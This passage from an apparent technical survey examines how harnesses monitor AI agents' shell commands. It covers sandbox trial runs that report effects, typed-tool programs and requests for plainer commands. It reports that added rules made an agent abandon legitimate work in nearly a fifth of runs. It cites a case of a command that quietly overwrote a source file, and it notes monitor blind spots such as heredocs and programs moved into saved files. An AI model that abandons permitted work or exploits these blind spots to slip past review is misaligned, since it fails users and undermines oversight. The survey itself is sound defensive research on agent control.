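*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running commands that nobody can read in a sandbox first and giving the reviewer a short report of their effects. In one case, a user asks the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled program. The program deploys the project but also replaces one of its source files with a comment. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, which the user had requested. The reviewer with the effects report could see the change to the source file and block the command without reading the program. The agent then copied the files itself.

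The overhead is small. The sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019.

A trial run seems the most promising way to handle unreadable commands, since the monitor can observe what a command does instead of guessing from its text. It works best for effects on local files and databases. It can't safely show what a command will do to a remote server, because sending the request may already have the effect. A long build would also have to run twice, unless the harness can keep the results of the trial.

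### Programs that can only call typed tools

A harness can let the agent write programs but restrict them to a fixed set of functions:

```
for issue in list_issues(project=7):
    if issue.stale:
        close_issue(issue.id)
```

A static checker can't determine from this text which issues the program will close. The harness doesn't need to predict that, because every call the program makes must go through it. When the loop reaches issue 412, the monitor receives `close_issue(412)` and can approve or refuse it. The developers only have to describe each function once. OpenAI's Codex relies on such descriptions when it asks for approval of any typed tool that its developers have labelled destructive.

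This design blocks whatever the functions don't cover. In the office benchmarks, restricted programs recovered little of the work that agents lost without a shell. The loss isn't always large, though. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 worked through 45 tasks in Claude Code with the shell removed, and its score stayed within one task of its normal runs. That is too few tasks to reliably detect a loss of a few percentage points, but the result is hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the 25 points in the simulated software company. The size of the loss probably depends on both the strength of the model and the choice of typed tools.

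Typed tools make an agent's actions clear, but the agent can still take the wrong one. For example, `close_issue(412)` is very easy to read, yet running it is a mistake if issue 412 belongs to a colleague. Most of the errors in AmPermBench would still occur with typed tools.

### Asking for plainer commands

The easiest remedy would be to instruct the agent to name files instead of using wildcards, to avoid loops where a few separate commands would do, and to edit with typed tools. None of the experiments described so far gave an agent such an instruction and counted the unreadable commands that remained. The nearest evidence is that Opus 4.7 made far fewer edits by shell redirection in Claude Code than in a generic harness, so its behavior can change with the harness.

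The syntax counts from office tasks roughly indicate the possible gain. If Opus-4.8 replaced every loop and condition with plain commands but kept its heredocs, its minimum unreadable share would fall from 24% to 10% in TheAgentCompany and from 58% to 17% in APEX-Agents, though miscounted loops may account for part of the drop. GPT-5.5's minimum wouldn't change, because it does so much of its work through programs in heredocs. The agents would also make more calls, since one loop may turn into several commands.

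A badly worded instruction could make the problem worse, for example if the agent kept its commands short by moving programs into saved files. Extra rules can also make an agent abandon legitimate work, as they did in nearly a fifth of runs in the Claude Haiku 4.5 experiment.

Asking the agent to declare a command's effects may work better than asking it to simplify the command's text. Claude Code already does this for network access. According to Anthropic, when the sandbox and auto mode are both on, the agent lists the hosts a command needs, and the reviewer considers the list along with the command. If the sandbox then limits the command to those hosts, the program it runs can be as complicated as the job requires.
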